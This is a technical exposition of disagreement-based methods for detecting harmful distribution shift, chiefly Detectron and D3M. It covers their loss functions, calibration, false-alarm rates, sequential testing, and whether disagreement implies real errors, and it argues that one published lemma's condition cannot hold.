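Rosenfeld and Garg had designed a different loss as part of a method for bounding a model's error on the target. It compares the score of the class f predicts with the average score of the other classes, using the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Marchant and colleagues prove that this loss is also inconsistent, though by a smaller margin. With five classes, g contradicts f once the target inputs outweigh the source examples by 1.6 to 1, and this threshold approaches 2 to 1 as the number of classes grows.

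The replacement that they propose is

ℓ̃ = −log(1 − probability that g gives to f's class).

This loss depends only on the probability g assigns to f's class, not on how g divides the rest. In the three-class table, the confident contradiction now has a loss of 0.01 and the nearly even split 0.42, so the contradiction is correctly favored. In the group of similar inputs, the best prediction still gives f's class 44%, but the remaining 56% may all go to one other class, in which case g contradicts f.

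Marchant and colleagues present this as the first consistent loss for any number of classes, but their proof assumes that g stops predicting f's class as soon as that class's probability falls below one half, which is true only for two classes. If g divides the 56% evenly among the other classes, the new loss is exactly as low as before, yet g agrees with f. The new loss therefore allows the right answer in cases where the disagreement cross-entropy excludes it, but does not guarantee it. In practice, training tends to favor the right answer because each step raises the other classes' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, which widens the lead of the most probable one.

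Marchant and colleagues compared the three losses on eight image datasets. They weighted source and target equally and trained only a linear layer on top of f's outputs. Their loss produced the largest disagreement discrepancy in 87.5% of cases. In one run on a mild shift between two sets of small photographs, the disagreement cross-entropy produced a discrepancy of 3 percentage points, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss about 8, and the new loss 17.

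They also tried the new loss inside Detectron, on the heart-disease records. Ginsberg and colleagues had used only two classes, healthy and diseased, and with two classes all three losses are the same. Marchant and colleagues used the original five severity levels, trained boosted trees with each loss, and repeated the test 500 times for each sample size. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that the test scores a sample from the target hospitals as more shifted than one from the source hospitals.

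| Number of new patients | Disagreement cross-entropy | Replacement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap at any of the three sizes. The improvement is largest where data are scarcest, which is where operators most need a better test, but this result comes from only one dataset.

The inconsistency theorem probably isn't the main explanation for this improvement. Detectron's weighting rule gives each source example a weight of 1 and all the target inputs together a weight slightly below 1. If a group of similar inputs contains even one source example that f gets right, that example outweighs all the target inputs, so g should agree with f. If the group contains no source example, g should contradict f. Either loss produces the right answer in both cases if training reaches the minimum.

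Training usually stops well before that, so the speed at which g moves away from f may matter more. Suppose there are five classes and g currently gives f's class 50%, the runner-up 40%, and the other three 10% in total. g is close to contradicting f, since the runner-up only has to overtake f's class. But the disagreement cross-entropy is lowest when each class other than f's gets 25%, so a training step lowers the runner-up's score as well as that of f's class. The replacement loss raises the runner-up's score, and for a small step of the same size, it closes the gap between the two scores about two and a half times as fast. Ginsberg and colleagues' settings for boosted trees allow only ten rounds of training, so this could make a large difference.

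Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three datasets: everyday photographs, lymph-node images and heart disease data. Only the photographs have more than two classes, so the results on the other two datasets would be the same with any of these losses.

### Several classifiers, one disagreement rate

A single CDC may contradict f in only one way, so Ginsberg and colleagues train an ensemble, one classifier at a time. Each new member starts from f again and is trained to contradict it on the target inputs that no earlier member has contradicted. The other target inputs are left out of its training data, so it can agree with f on them. The ensemble's disagreement rate is the share of target inputs on which at least one member contradicts f. In the tests, the ensemble has at most five members, and training stops sooner if no uncontradicted target inputs are left.

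The ensemble can turn a small difference between source and target into a larger one. Suppose each member contradicts f on 10% of the remaining inputs if the sample comes from the source, and on 20% if it comes from the target. After five members, the ensemble's disagreement rates are 41% and 67%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 26. But after twenty members, the rates are 88% and 99%, and the gap has shrunk to 11 points.

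To check that training worked as intended, Ginsberg and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the source. The target was CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers later collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The two sets look alike, but f's accuracy falls from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1. In 100 runs with 50 images each, the ensembles disagreed with f more often on CIFAR-10.1 than on unseen CIFAR-10 images at every ensemble size from one to ten. The ensemble members stayed about as accurate as f on source data.

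### When to stop training

If the unlabeled inputs come from the source, g can't learn a general rule for disagreeing with f on them, because any such rule would also make g wrong on many source examples. But a large network can still memorize the unlabeled inputs one by one. After enough training, the disagreement rate is 100% on both source and target samples, so comparing the two rates is useless.

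Ginsberg and colleagues tracked how disagreement grows on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, using samples of 100 images. They trained each constrained disagreement classifier (CDC) on a single batch of 512 images, made up of the sample and source training images. After each batch, they removed the sample images on which the new classifier disagreed with the original, and they continued for up to 150 batches. The disagreement rate rose much faster for CIFAR-10.1 than for unseen CIFAR-10 images. The gap was widest after about 50 batches, then narrowed as both rates approached 100%. After only ten batches, the disagreement rate already separated shifted from unshifted samples almost perfectly.

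The limit on lost validation accuracy gives some protection against memorization. Ginsberg and colleagues often saw accuracy on unseen source data fall when they trained a model for many epochs to contradict f on a small source sample. But memorizing a few dozen inputs may barely reduce accuracy on other inputs, so a large network could contradict f on the whole sample before it reaches the limit. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore also recommend a fixed training budget, chosen so that the disagreement rate on unseen source data ends up around 0.5. The best value depends on the dataset and the learning algorithm.

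A simple calculation supports this figure. In the example with rates of 10% and 20% per member, the gap is widest after six members, when the disagreement rate on the source is 47%. If training overturns predictions on target inputs at a steady rate that is twice the rate for source inputs, the gap peaks when the source disagreement rate reaches about 50%. The peak comes at about 63% if the target inputs are overturned only slightly faster than the source inputs, and at about 37% if they are overturned four times as fast. Real training does not proceed at a steady rate, and the widest gap isn't always the most reliable one, but a budget near the middle is a reasonable choice when the strength of the shift is unknown.

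The budget must be the same for the target sample and the source samples it is compared with. Ginsberg and colleagues allow the operator to tune it on either kind of sample. Tuning on source data is safer, because a budget tuned on the target sample is adapted to that sample but not to the source samples. Tuning on source data also lets the operator settle every detail of the training before any new inputs arrive.

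## How does a disagreement rate become a hypothesis test?

To interpret a disagreement rate, the operator needs to know what rate to expect when nothing has shifted. If an ensemble contradicts f on 25 of 50 new inputs, the inputs may be unusual, or its networks may have memorized them. One way to rule out memorization is to measure disagreement only on inputs the ensemble has never seen.

### Measuring disagreement on unseen inputs

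The operator splits the target sample in half, trains g to contradict f on one half, and counts how often g contradicts f on the other. The operator makes the same count on source data that neither f nor g has seen. Ginsberg suggests comparing the two counts with an exact test for proportions, such as Fisher's or Barnard's. Fisher's test takes the total number of contradictions as given and computes how often chance would put at least as many of them among the target inputs as were observed there. With ten inputs on each side, three contradictions on the target and one on the source give a p-value of 0.29, while six on the target and one on the source give 0.03.

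Ginsberg and colleagues support this approach with their Theorem 1. Take a fixed g, and draw n fresh inputs from the target and n from the source. The theorem states that P and Q must differ if the probability that g contradicts f more often on the target inputs than on the source inputs exceeds

p* = ½ (1 − 4^(−n) × C(2n, n)),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items out of 2n. To derive the bound, suppose that P = Q, and let X and Y be the numbers of contradictions among the target and source inputs.

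1. g contradicts f on every fresh input with the same probability q, so X and Y have the same distribution.
2. By symmetry, X > Y is exactly as likely as Y > X, and ties take up the remaining probability. Therefore Pr[X > Y] = ½ (1 − Pr[X = Y]).
3. Ties are rarest when the counts are most spread out, which happens at q = ½.
4. At q = ½, contradictions behave like heads in fair coin tosses. X equals Y exactly when the X heads among the target inputs and the n − Y tails among the source inputs add up to n. Heads and tails are equally likely, so this has the same probability as n heads in 2n tosses, which is C(2n, n) / 4^n.

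For n = 10, the probability of a tie is at least C(20, 10)/4^10 = 184,756/1,048,576 ≈ 0.18, so p* is about 0.41. For n = 50, p* is 0.46, and it approaches ½ as n grows.

The theorem is about detecting shift, whether or not the shift is harmful. Its proof doesn't involve the errors of f, so a g that disagrees with f on night arrivals could reveal the invented hospital's shift toward night arrivals, even though that shift is harmless.

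The theorem also bounds a probability that the operator does not observe, since the operator sees only one pair of counts. Even without any shift, the target count can be larger in up to 41% of experiments with n = 10, so seeing this once is almost no evidence of shift. An exact test is more informative because it uses the size of the difference as well as its direction.

Ginsberg mentions a Bayesian alternative, which converts the two observed rates into a probability that g disagrees more on the target. This probability depends on what the operator assumes beforehand. Suppose the source rate is 10% and the operator starts by considering every target rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The probability that the target rate is higher is then 90% before the operator sees any target inputs. It rises to 95% after g disagrees on four of 20 target inputs, although an unshifted target would produce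 four or more disagreements 13% of the time.

### Why Detectron does not split the sample

Splitting a small sample leaves fewer target inputs for measuring disagreement, which lowers the test's power. Suppose g disagrees with f on 10% of fresh source inputs and 30% of fresh target inputs, and a large archive establishes the source rate precisely. The table shows how the power of a test at the 5% level depends on the number of target inputs left for measurement.

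| Target inputs measured | Contradictions needed for an alarm | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 96% |
| 25 | 6 | 81% |
| 10 | 4 | 35% |
| 5 | 3 | 16% |

With ten new patients, splitting reduces the power from 35% to 16%. The real loss is larger, because g then has only five patients from which to learn how the target differs, so it will probably disagree with f on fewer of the other five.

Detectron instead trains the ensemble on the whole target sample and measures disagreement on the same inputs. This rate overestimates disagreement on fresh inputs, because g was trained to contradict f on these ones. But disagreement can rise faster on a shifted sample than on an unshifted one, as it did on CIFAR-10.1, so the rate is still informative if training stops early.

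The comparison is valid only because Detectron runs the same procedure on source samples of the same size. If P = Q, the target sample is one more random sample from the source. Memorization inflates its disagreement rate as much as the others, and its rate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 100 source samples and no ties, the probability that the target's rate is among the five highest of the 101 is 5/101, or about 5%.

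This argument fails if the procedure differs between source and target samples in any way that affects disagreement. Source samples of 100 inputs would be a poor comparison for a target sample of 50, because a network can memorize 50 inputs more easily and because the weight λ depends on the sample size. The source inputs must also be ones that f did not train on. Otherwise, the loss would reward g for both agreeing and disagreeing with f on the same inputs. The source disagreement rates would then be too low, and the test would raise too many alarms.

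### The algorithm step by step

1. Set aside a pool of source data that f has not used for training or validation.
2. Draw a random sample from the pool, as large as the target sample.
3. Train up to five CDCs in turn to contradict f on this sample, and record the ensemble's disagreement rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 rates, using a new sample and new random seeds each time. These are the calibration runs.
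5. Take the 95th percentile of the 100 rates as the threshold.
6. Apply step 3 once to the target sample, and raise an alarm if its disagreement rate is above the threshold.

The first five steps use only the size of the target sample, so the operator can complete them before any new inputs arrive.

Suppose the target sample contains 50 images, and the five highest counts in the 100 calibration runs are 26, 25, 25, 24 and 24 contradictions. The threshold is the fifth-highest count, 24 out of 50, or 48%. The test raises an alarm if the ensemble contradicts f on 25 target images, but not on 24, because the rate must be strictly above the threshold.

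The operator can also compute a p-value by counting the target run together with the calibration runs that reached at least the same count:

p = (1 + number of calibration runs with at least as many contradictions) / 101.

The p-value is 4/101 (about 4%) for 25 contradictions and 6/101 (about 6%) for 24. The smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so 100 calibration runs are too few for a test at, say, the 0.1% level.

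These counts are invented, but they resemble Ginsberg's results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. With 50 images per sample, the ensembles disagreed with f on roughly 12 to 26 images in the calibration runs and roughly 20 to 35 in the target runs. The two ranges overlap, but 83% of the target runs were above the threshold, so an operator with a single target sample would have had about an 83% chance of an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues estimated such figures by training ensembles in 600 runs for samples of 10, 20 and 50 images.

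### Using entropy instead of disagreement

Counting contradictions discards information. With two classes, an ensemble member that gives f's class 51% still counts as agreeing with f, although training may have moved it most of the way to a contradiction. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the test, based on how uncertain the models are as a group.

For each input x, the entropy version averages the probabilities from f and the k members of the ensemble:

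p̂_c = (f_c(x) + sum of g_c(x) over the k members) / (k + 1),

where f_c(x) and g_c(x) are the probabilities that f and a member g give to class c. It then computes the entropy of the average,

H(x) = −sum of p̂_c log p̂_c over all classes c.

The entropy is 0 when the average gives one class a probability of 100%, and highest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, the maximum is log 2, or about 0.69.

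Suppose f gives its preferred class 95%, and there are five CDCs. If all five give that class 90%, the average across all six models is 91% and the entropy is 0.31. If one of the CDCs instead gives it only 10%, the average falls to 78% and the entropy rises to 0.53. If all five give it 55%, the average is 62% and the entropy is 0.67, but this case adds nothing to the disagreement rate because all five still prefer the same class as f.

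A run on 50 inputs produces 50 entropies, which Detectron turns into a decision as follows:

1. For each calibration run, compare its 50 entropies with the pooled entropies of the other 99 runs, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and record the p-value.
2. Take the 5th percentile of the 100 p-values as the threshold.
3. Compare the 50 entropies from the target run with the pooled entropies of 99 randomly chosen calibration runs, using the same test.
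4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below the threshold.

The alarm threshold comes from the calibration runs because a simpler 5% cutoff on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value would assume that the 50 entropies are independent. They all come from the same ensemble, so if training happens to move that ensemble unusually far from f, many of the entropies rise together, and the p-value can be very small without any shift. The calibration runs have the same dependence, so the threshold accounts for it.

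The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is two-sided, so it also responds when the entropies are unusually low. It could therefore flag a target of very easy inputs, on which no CDC can move far from f. A one-sided version would avoid this. The disagreement test is already one-sided, since it flags a target only when the disagreement rate is high.

### Is the false positive rate really 5%?

Ginsberg describes the threshold as fixing the significance level at 5%. The level is 5% on average over many possible sets of calibration runs, but an operator has only one set, and the threshold from that set may be too high or too low.

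Let r be the test's true false positive rate, the probability that a new run on unshifted data exceeds the chosen threshold. Suppose the calibration runs are independent, their disagreement rates are continuous, so there are no ties, and the threshold is the fifth highest of the 100 rates. Four runs are then above the threshold, each with probability r, and 95 are below it, each with probability 1 − r. The density of r is therefore proportional to r⁴(1 − r)⁹⁵, which is the Beta(5, 96) distribution. Its mean is 5/101, or 4.95%, and its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points. If many operators each calibrated a test this way, about nine in ten would have a true false positive rate between 2.0% and 8.9%.

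More calibration runs reduce this variation, to a standard deviation of about 0.7 points with 1,000 runs. The false positive rate also depends slightly on how the percentile is defined. By default, NumPy, a common numerical library, places the 95th percentile of 100 values just above the sixth highest, which raises the average rate to about 5.9%. In the example with 50 images, this would lower the threshold from 24 to 23.05, so 24 contradictions would be enough for an alarm.

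The same uncertainty affects published power figures, because a test whose threshold happens to be low detects more shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues also report the AUC, which does not depend on a single threshold. For the disagreement version on CIFAR-10.1, the AUC is 0.80 with 10 images, 0.90 with 20 and 0.98 with 50.

#### Ties in small samples

With ten inputs, the disagreement rate has only eleven possible values, so ties are common. Suppose the ensemble contradicts f on each unshifted input independently with probability ½. Then no threshold gives a false positive rate of exactly 5%, because the probability of at least eight contradictions is 5.5% and the probability of at least nine is 1.1%.

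In this example, the fifth-highest of 100 calibration counts is eight about two-thirds of the time. An alarm then requires nine contradictions, and the false positive rate is 1.1%. In nearly all other cases the count is seven, so an alarm requires eight contradictions and the rate is 5.5%. The rule is therefore usually stricter than the operator intended, which reduces the test's power where the sample is smallest.

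D3M, a disagreement test that Nguyen and colleagues propose for monitoring deployed models without training new classifiers on the target inputs, treats ties differently: it raises an alarm when the disagreement rate equals or exceeds the threshold. In the example, this rule gives a false positive rate of 5.5% when the threshold is eight, but 17% when it is seven. The p-value formula above avoids both the excess false positives and the arbitrary choice of percentile because it counts every tie against an alarm. The entropy version has few ties because entropies can take almost any value.

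#### A small pool of source data

The calibration runs are independent only if each one uses new source data, but operators usually draw every sample from a single pool. In the heart-disease experiment, Ginsberg and colleagues had only about 119 held-out source patients, so two random samples of 50 would share 21 patients on average.

Reusing the pool makes the threshold less reliable. The 119 patients may happen to be harder to contradict than source patients in general, which would make all the calibration rates too low. Samples from the same small pool also resemble each other more than fresh samples would, so the calibration rates vary too little and their 95th percentile is too close to their average.

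A rough calculation suggests that a pool of 119 patients could raise the false positive rate on fresh patients from 5% to about 15%, averaged over possible pools. With a pool of 2,000, the rate is about 5.4%. The calculation assumes that some patients are always contradictable and the others never are, that the operator draws each sample without repeating a patient, and that the counts approximately follow a normal distribution. Real training is partly random, which adds the same variation to calibration and target runs and makes the increase smaller. A check that draws its test samples from the same 119 patients would not reveal the problem.

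D3M draws its calibration samples with replacement, so the same patient can appear more than once in a sample. This restores the missing variation between samples but does not make the pool more representative. In the calculation with 119 patients, the false positive rate would be about 8%.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed experimentally that calibration can fail. They allowed a false positive rate of 10% and measured the rate on source data that D3M had not used for training or calibration. Some runs exceeded the limit, so they repeated the experiment with new random seeds until they had ten runs below it, and reported the power from those ten. Some excess is unsurprising, because even with perfect calibration the measured rate would be above 10% about half the time. But they also found that with unsuitable settings, D3M fits its threshold so closely to the calibration data that it flags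 every sample, shifted or not.

They advise operators to measure the false positive rate on separate source data before deployment, and to increase the number of calibration rounds or change the settings if the rate is too high. The same check would work for Detectron, but each test sample requires training another ensemble, and a pool of 119 patients leaves few for the check.

#### New inputs that arrive in clusters

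Ginsberg's null hypothesis is that the expected disagreement rate is no higher on the target than on the source. The calibration runs cover only the narrower case in which the target sample is a random draw from the source distribution.

A target can have the same average disagreement as the source but vary more from sample to sample. For example, a hospital's patients in one week may include a family with the same infection, or several victims of one accident. If the ensemble can contradict f on one patient in such a group, it can probably contradict f on the others. Suppose the disagreement rate has the same average but varies 1.5 times as much from week to week as between random samples from the archive. A normal approximation then gives a false positive rate of about 14%. If the archive is long enough, the operator can reduce this problem by calibrating on whole past weeks instead of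 random patients.

### Testing every week

Even a perfectly calibrated test raises false alarms if the operator runs it often enough. With independent weekly tests at the 5% level and no shift, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%, and the expected number is 2.6.

If the operator uses the same 100 calibration runs all year, the weekly tests are not quite independent, because a threshold that starts too low stays too low. Averaged over the Beta(5, 96) distribution of the true weekly false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 88%. It is 65% if the true weekly rate is 2%, and over 99% if the rate is 8.9%.

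A simple correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. With 52 tests, each must use a significance level below 0.1%. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration runs is 1/(n + 1), so reaching that level requires at least 1,039 runs. Each weekly test would also detect far fewer real shifts. Another option is to act only after two alarms in a row. If the tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, two consecutive false alarms occur in about 11% of years. However, the operator must wait an extra week, and a moderate shift may not produce two consecutive alarms.

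The usual answer is sequential testing, which accumulates evidence over time and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. In one method, the operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it each week by 1/(2√p), where p is that week's p-value, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If nothing has shifted, the weekly factor averages at most 1, so the score does not tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

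With 100 calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which multiplies the score by 5, so two such weeks in a row are enough to raise an alarm. Four consecutive weeks with p = 0.05 are also enough. A week with p = 0.5 lowers the score by about 30%. The method can thus detect persistent moderate shifts that a strict weekly threshold would miss. However, each p-value must be valid regardless of what happened in earlier weeks, which generally requires new calibration runs on new source data every week, or 5,200 runs a year for Detectron.

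Podkopaev and Ramdas detect harmful shifts with a sequential test on the model's actual errors. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, this test therefore needs correct labels for the target inputs, either immediately or after a delay.

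## Does disagreement mean that the model makes more mistakes?

An alarm from a well-calibrated disagreement test is evidence that f is easier to contradict on the new inputs than on source inputs. The operator wants to know whether f also makes more mistakes on the new inputs. Detectron and D3M both define a harmful shift in terms of disagreement, so the answer depends on how closely their definitions correspond to changes in the error rate.

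### The generalization region

A model often works on inputs unlike any in its training data. Ginsberg and colleagues call the range of inputs on which it works its generalization region, R. To show that R can extend beyond the training data, they trained a small image network on handwritten digits rotated counterclockwise by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees, and tested it every 5 degrees from −25 to 125. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle tested from −5 to 85 degrees. Digits rotated by 10 degrees are therefore a harmless covariate shift for this network.

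R depends on the model's architecture, training algorithm and data. Ginsberg and colleagues consider it intractable to describe R exactly. They propose training other models with the same R to detect when inputs fall outside it. If these models disagree on new inputs, those inputs must lie outside R.

When f and g disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. So if each errs on at most 2% of some set of inputs, they can disagree on at most 4% of it. If they disagree on 30%, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them errs on 15% or more.

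The weak point is the assumption that g has the same R as f. Training checks g's accuracy only on source data. In the digit example, g could remain accurate at the five training angles but fail at 85 degrees, where f still works. All the extra disagreement would then come from g's mistakes.

### Two definitions based on disagreement

The formal definition in Detectron leaves R out. A covariate shift is harmful, for a given model class and loss limit α, if the class contains two or more models such that

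- each has a loss of at most α on the source, and
- they are more likely to disagree with one another on a target input than on a source input.

The first inequality in Ginsberg and colleagues' formula is reversed, so the formula requires models to have a loss above α. This is a misprint, because their verbal definition and the formula in Ginsberg's thesis both require a loss of at most α. The thesis also restricts the class to models that the training algorithm can learn from source data. This excludes models that fit the source data but that the developers' method would never produce.

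Nguyen and colleagues separate the event that operators care about from the event that a test can look for. Post-deployment deterioration (PDD) means that the error rate of f is higher on the target than on the source. This is the ordinary meaning of harm, with a tolerance of zero, and it includes cases where the correct labels have changed. Disagreement-based deterioration (D-PDD) means that the model class contains some h such that

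- f and h both have a source error of at most ε_f, and
- Pr_Q[h ≠ f] > Pr_P[h ≠ f].

Their analysis covers two classes and labels without noise, and they set ε_f to the source error of f itself.

D-PDD requires f to be one of the models that disagree, but Detectron's definition doesn't. Suppose two good models disagree with f on the same 4% of source inputs, and so never disagree with each other on the source. On the target, each disagrees with f on a different 2% of inputs. They therefore disagree with each other on 4% of target inputs, so the shift is harmful by Detectron's definition. But each disagrees with f less often on the target than on the source, so neither is evidence of D-PDD.

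### How much disagreement is possible?

Nguyen and colleagues write H_p for the set of models in the class whose source error is at most ε_f. Three numbers describe how far these models can depart from f:

- ε_p is the highest disagreement rate with f that any model in H_p reaches on the source.
- ε_q is the highest such rate on the target.
- ξ is the largest disagreement discrepancy between f and any model in H_p, that is, the largest value of Pr_Q[h ≠ f] − Pr_P[h ≠ f].

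D-PDD occurs exactly when ξ is above 0, and ξ can't be negative because f belongs to H_p and never disagrees with itself. This quantity is an instance of the localized discrepancy of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, with H_p as the neighborhood of f.

An ideal version of D3M, with a perfect search over H_p, compares ε_q with ε_p instead of computing ξ. The operator can estimate ε_p before deployment and ε_q afterward, without having source and target data at the same time. The price is that different models may reach the two maxima. The quantities satisfy

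ξ ≥ ε_q − ε_p ≥ ξ − 2ε_f.

The left side holds because the model that disagrees most on the target disagrees with f on at most ε_p of the source. The right side holds because ε_q is at least ξ, and two models with source errors of at most ε_f disagree on at most 2ε_f of the source. D-PDD occurs whenever ε_q exceeds ε_p, but it can also occur when ε_q does not exceed ε_p.

Nguyen and colleagues also relate ξ to the total variation distance between source and target, TV, through a quantity η. To define η, they build an artificial distribution U. Half of its inputs come from the source and carry the label that f predicts, and half come from the target and carry the opposite label. η is the lowest error on U of any model in H_p, minus the lowest error of any classifier at all. The relation follows in four steps:

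1. The error of h on U is ½(Pr_P[h ≠ f] + Pr_Q[h = f]), which equals ½(1 − (Pr_Q[h ≠ f] − Pr_P[h ≠ f])).
2. The best model in H_p makes the difference in the inner brackets as large as possible, so its error is ½(1 − ξ).
3. The best classifier of all contradicts f exactly where inputs are more common in the target than in the source. Its error is ½(1 − TV).
4. Subtracting gives η = ½(TV − ξ), and therefore

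ξ = TV − 2η.

Total variation includes every difference between the distributions, and 2η is the part that no good model can turn into disagreement with f. The equation doesn't make ξ easier to compute, since finding η requires the same search through H_p, but it shows how the model class affects whether a shift counts as deteriorating. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, η can be low for a very flexible class, so most shifts count as deteriorating. For a simple class, η can be high, and the same shifts may not count.

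### The same data with opposite verdicts

A small example shows how strong this dependence is. Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive above 0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, so the two ranges don't overlap and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The deployed model predicts positive for everything above 0.5, so it makes no mistakes on the source and ε_f = 0.

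Suppose first that the class consists of threshold classifiers, which predict positive above some number t. Only t = 0.5 fits the source perfectly, so no good model disagrees with f anywhere on the target. Therefore ξ = 0 and η = ½.

Now suppose the class consists of interval classifiers, which predict positive between two numbers and negative elsewhere. The deployed model f can be the interval from 0.5 to 2, which gives the same predictions as before on all the data. But the interval from 0.5 to 1 fits the source just as well and disagrees with f on every target input. Now ξ = 1 and η = 0.

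The inputs, the source labels and the predictions of f are the same in both cases, but the verdict changes from no deterioration to the largest possible deterioration. Neither verdict depends on the correct labels between 1 and 2, which could be all positive or all negative:

| Correct label between 1 and 2 | Error of f on the target | Verdict with thresholds | Verdict with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
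| Positive | 0% | no D-PDD, correct | D-PDD, false alarm |
| Negative | 100% | no D-PDD, missed | D-PDD, correct |

Thresholds give the wrong result in the bottom row because the true rule is not a threshold. An operator can't tell this from the data, because every source input is consistent with a threshold. They could rule out the problem only by knowing something about the task, for example that risk always rises with the measured quantity.

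In the threshold class, ε_q − ε_p can also fall as far below ξ as the inequality permits. If f has its threshold at 0.55, its source error is 5% and H_p contains the thresholds from 0.45 to 0.55. The threshold at 0.45 disagrees with f on 10% of the source, and no threshold in H_p disagrees with f on the target. Therefore ε_p = 0.10, ε_q = 0 and ξ = 0, so ε_q − ε_p is −0.10, which equals ξ − 2ε_f.

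Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate the same dependence with points in a plane and a true boundary that is a quadratic curve. One of their targets lies close to the training data. Quadratic classifiers that fit the training data all make the same predictions there, but polynomials of degree three or higher can differ, so the shift is benign for the quadratic class and harmful for the higher-degree class.

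### Real harm implies disagreement

One direction does hold, under three assumptions: the correct label for each input has not changed, the true rule f* belongs to the model class, and f* meets the source error limit. Without label noise, f* makes no errors and meets any limit. The argument is the one behind the discrepancy distance: an error of f is a disagreement with f*. If f makes more mistakes on the target, f* is therefore a model in H_p that contradicts it more often there, and

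error on Q − error on P ≤ ξ.

If ξ is 0, the error rate of f has not risen, and if ξ is 0.06, it has risen by at most 6 points. An operator can rely on this bound only if the search for contradictions is thorough and the sample is large enough, since a real test estimates disagreement from a few dozen inputs.

The assumption about label noise matters because without it, f can make more mistakes even though ξ = 0. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have a condition that is fatal in 30% of cases, and that nothing in their records indicates which of them will die. The best prediction for all of them is survival. If f makes this prediction and is right about everyone else, its error rate is 3%. If the condition then becomes four times as common, the error rate rises to 12%. But predicting death for any of these patients would raise the source error above 3%, so H_p contains no model that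 contradicts f on a noticeable share of them, and ξ = 0.

A looser limit on source error would help here. Detectron lets a constrained disagreement classifier lose up to 5 points of accuracy, and predicting death for the whole group lowers accuracy by only 4, so the disagreement rate could rise from 10% to 40%. Nguyen and colleagues name the assumption of noise-free labels as one of D3M's two main limitations.

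### Disagreement does not imply real harm

The converse fails because h may be the model that is wrong. With two classes, whenever f and h disagree, exactly one of them is right. A disagreement rate of 40% on the target means that their error rates add up to at least 40%, but it doesn't determine how the errors are divided. There is no reason to expect an even split, since the search selects h for disagreeing with f, not for accuracy on the target.

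The two shifts in the invented hospital show how much a larger model class adds. The deployed model misses the 2% of source patients who are below 35 °C, so ε_f is 2%. The table gives ξ for a class of rules that use only temperature and for one that contains every rule on temperature and arrival time. All entries are in percentage points.

| | Night shift | Cold shift |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 40 | 6 |
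| Rise in the error rate of f | 0 | 6 |
| ξ, rules on temperature only | 0 | 6 |
| ξ, all rules on both features | 2.7 | 6 |

For the cold shift, ξ equals the real damage with either class. For the night shift, it does so with temperature rules but not with the larger class. The model responsible for the 2.7 points correctly predicts death for all cold patients, which avoids the errors f makes on 2% of the source. But it wrongly predicts death for a group of night arrivals with ordinary temperatures, who also make up 2% of the source. Its source error therefore equals that of f, so it belongs to H_p. When night arrivals increase from 30% to 70% of patients, this group grows from 2% to 4.7%, which raises the disagreement rate from 4% to 6.7% even though f is right about everyone in the group.

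Even so, 2.7 points is far less than the total variation of 40 points, so the limit on source error removes most of the irrelevant change. With an additional tolerance of 5 points, as in Detectron, the largest discrepancy would be 9.3 points. The tolerance that helps with noisy labels therefore also makes harmless shifts look more harmful.

A supporter of these definitions can reply that error is the wrong standard. Ginsberg argues that if several models are reliable on the source but disagree on the target, nobody can claim to know the correct predictions there. Nguyen and colleagues similarly describe a shift as deteriorating when it leaves the performance of f uncertain. In the interval example, f may be right about every number between 1 and 2, but nothing in the source data supports trusting it there. For a hospital, that could justify checking some predictions by hand. It's a weaker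 reason to withdraw the model. An operator who reports such an alarm as a rise in errors claims more than the test can support.

### A lemma whose condition cannot hold

Nguyen and colleagues try to close the gap with a lemma (Lemma A.1) that states when PDD and D-PDD are equivalent. It assumes that the correct labels have not changed and that the total variation distance between source and target is at most κ. The two kinds of deterioration are then supposed to be equivalent if the disagreement gap is large enough:

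Pr_Q[f ≠ h] − Pr_P[f ≠ h] ≥ 2(κ + ε),

where ε limits the source errors of f and h.

This condition can't hold in any case of interest. Total variation limits how much the probability of any set of inputs can differ between source and target, including the set on which f and h disagree, so the gap on the left is at most κ. The condition therefore requires κ ≥ 2κ + 2ε, which is possible only if κ and ε are both 0, and then source and target are identical and there is no deterioration of either kind. With κ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, for example, the lemma requires a gap of 0.30, but the largest possible gap is 0.10.

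The proof itself uses the bound that makes the condition impossible. One step replaces the difference between the two disagreement rates with κ, and the next requires that same difference to be more than twice κ. The error is still present in the November 2025 version, which is labelled NeurIPS 2025.

The lemma would still fail with a different constant. In the interval example the gap is 1, its maximum, and f may still be right about every target input. The labeled source data and unlabeled target data are the same whether f or h is right, so no condition on the size of the gap can guarantee real harm.

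What would be enough is a limit on the target errors of h, because

error of f on Q ≥ Pr_Q[f ≠ h] − error of h on Q.

If h disagrees with f on 30% of the target data and is wrong on at most 10% of it, then f is wrong on at least 20%. But showing that h is wrong on at most 10% requires target labels or further assumptions about the task.

The proof that real harm implies a disagreeing model does not use the gap condition, so that half of the claimed equivalence still holds. But a proof that D3M rarely raises an alarm without D-PDD doesn't show that it rarely raises one without real harm, since the night shift can count as D-PDD.

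### Do contradictions fall on mistakes in practice?

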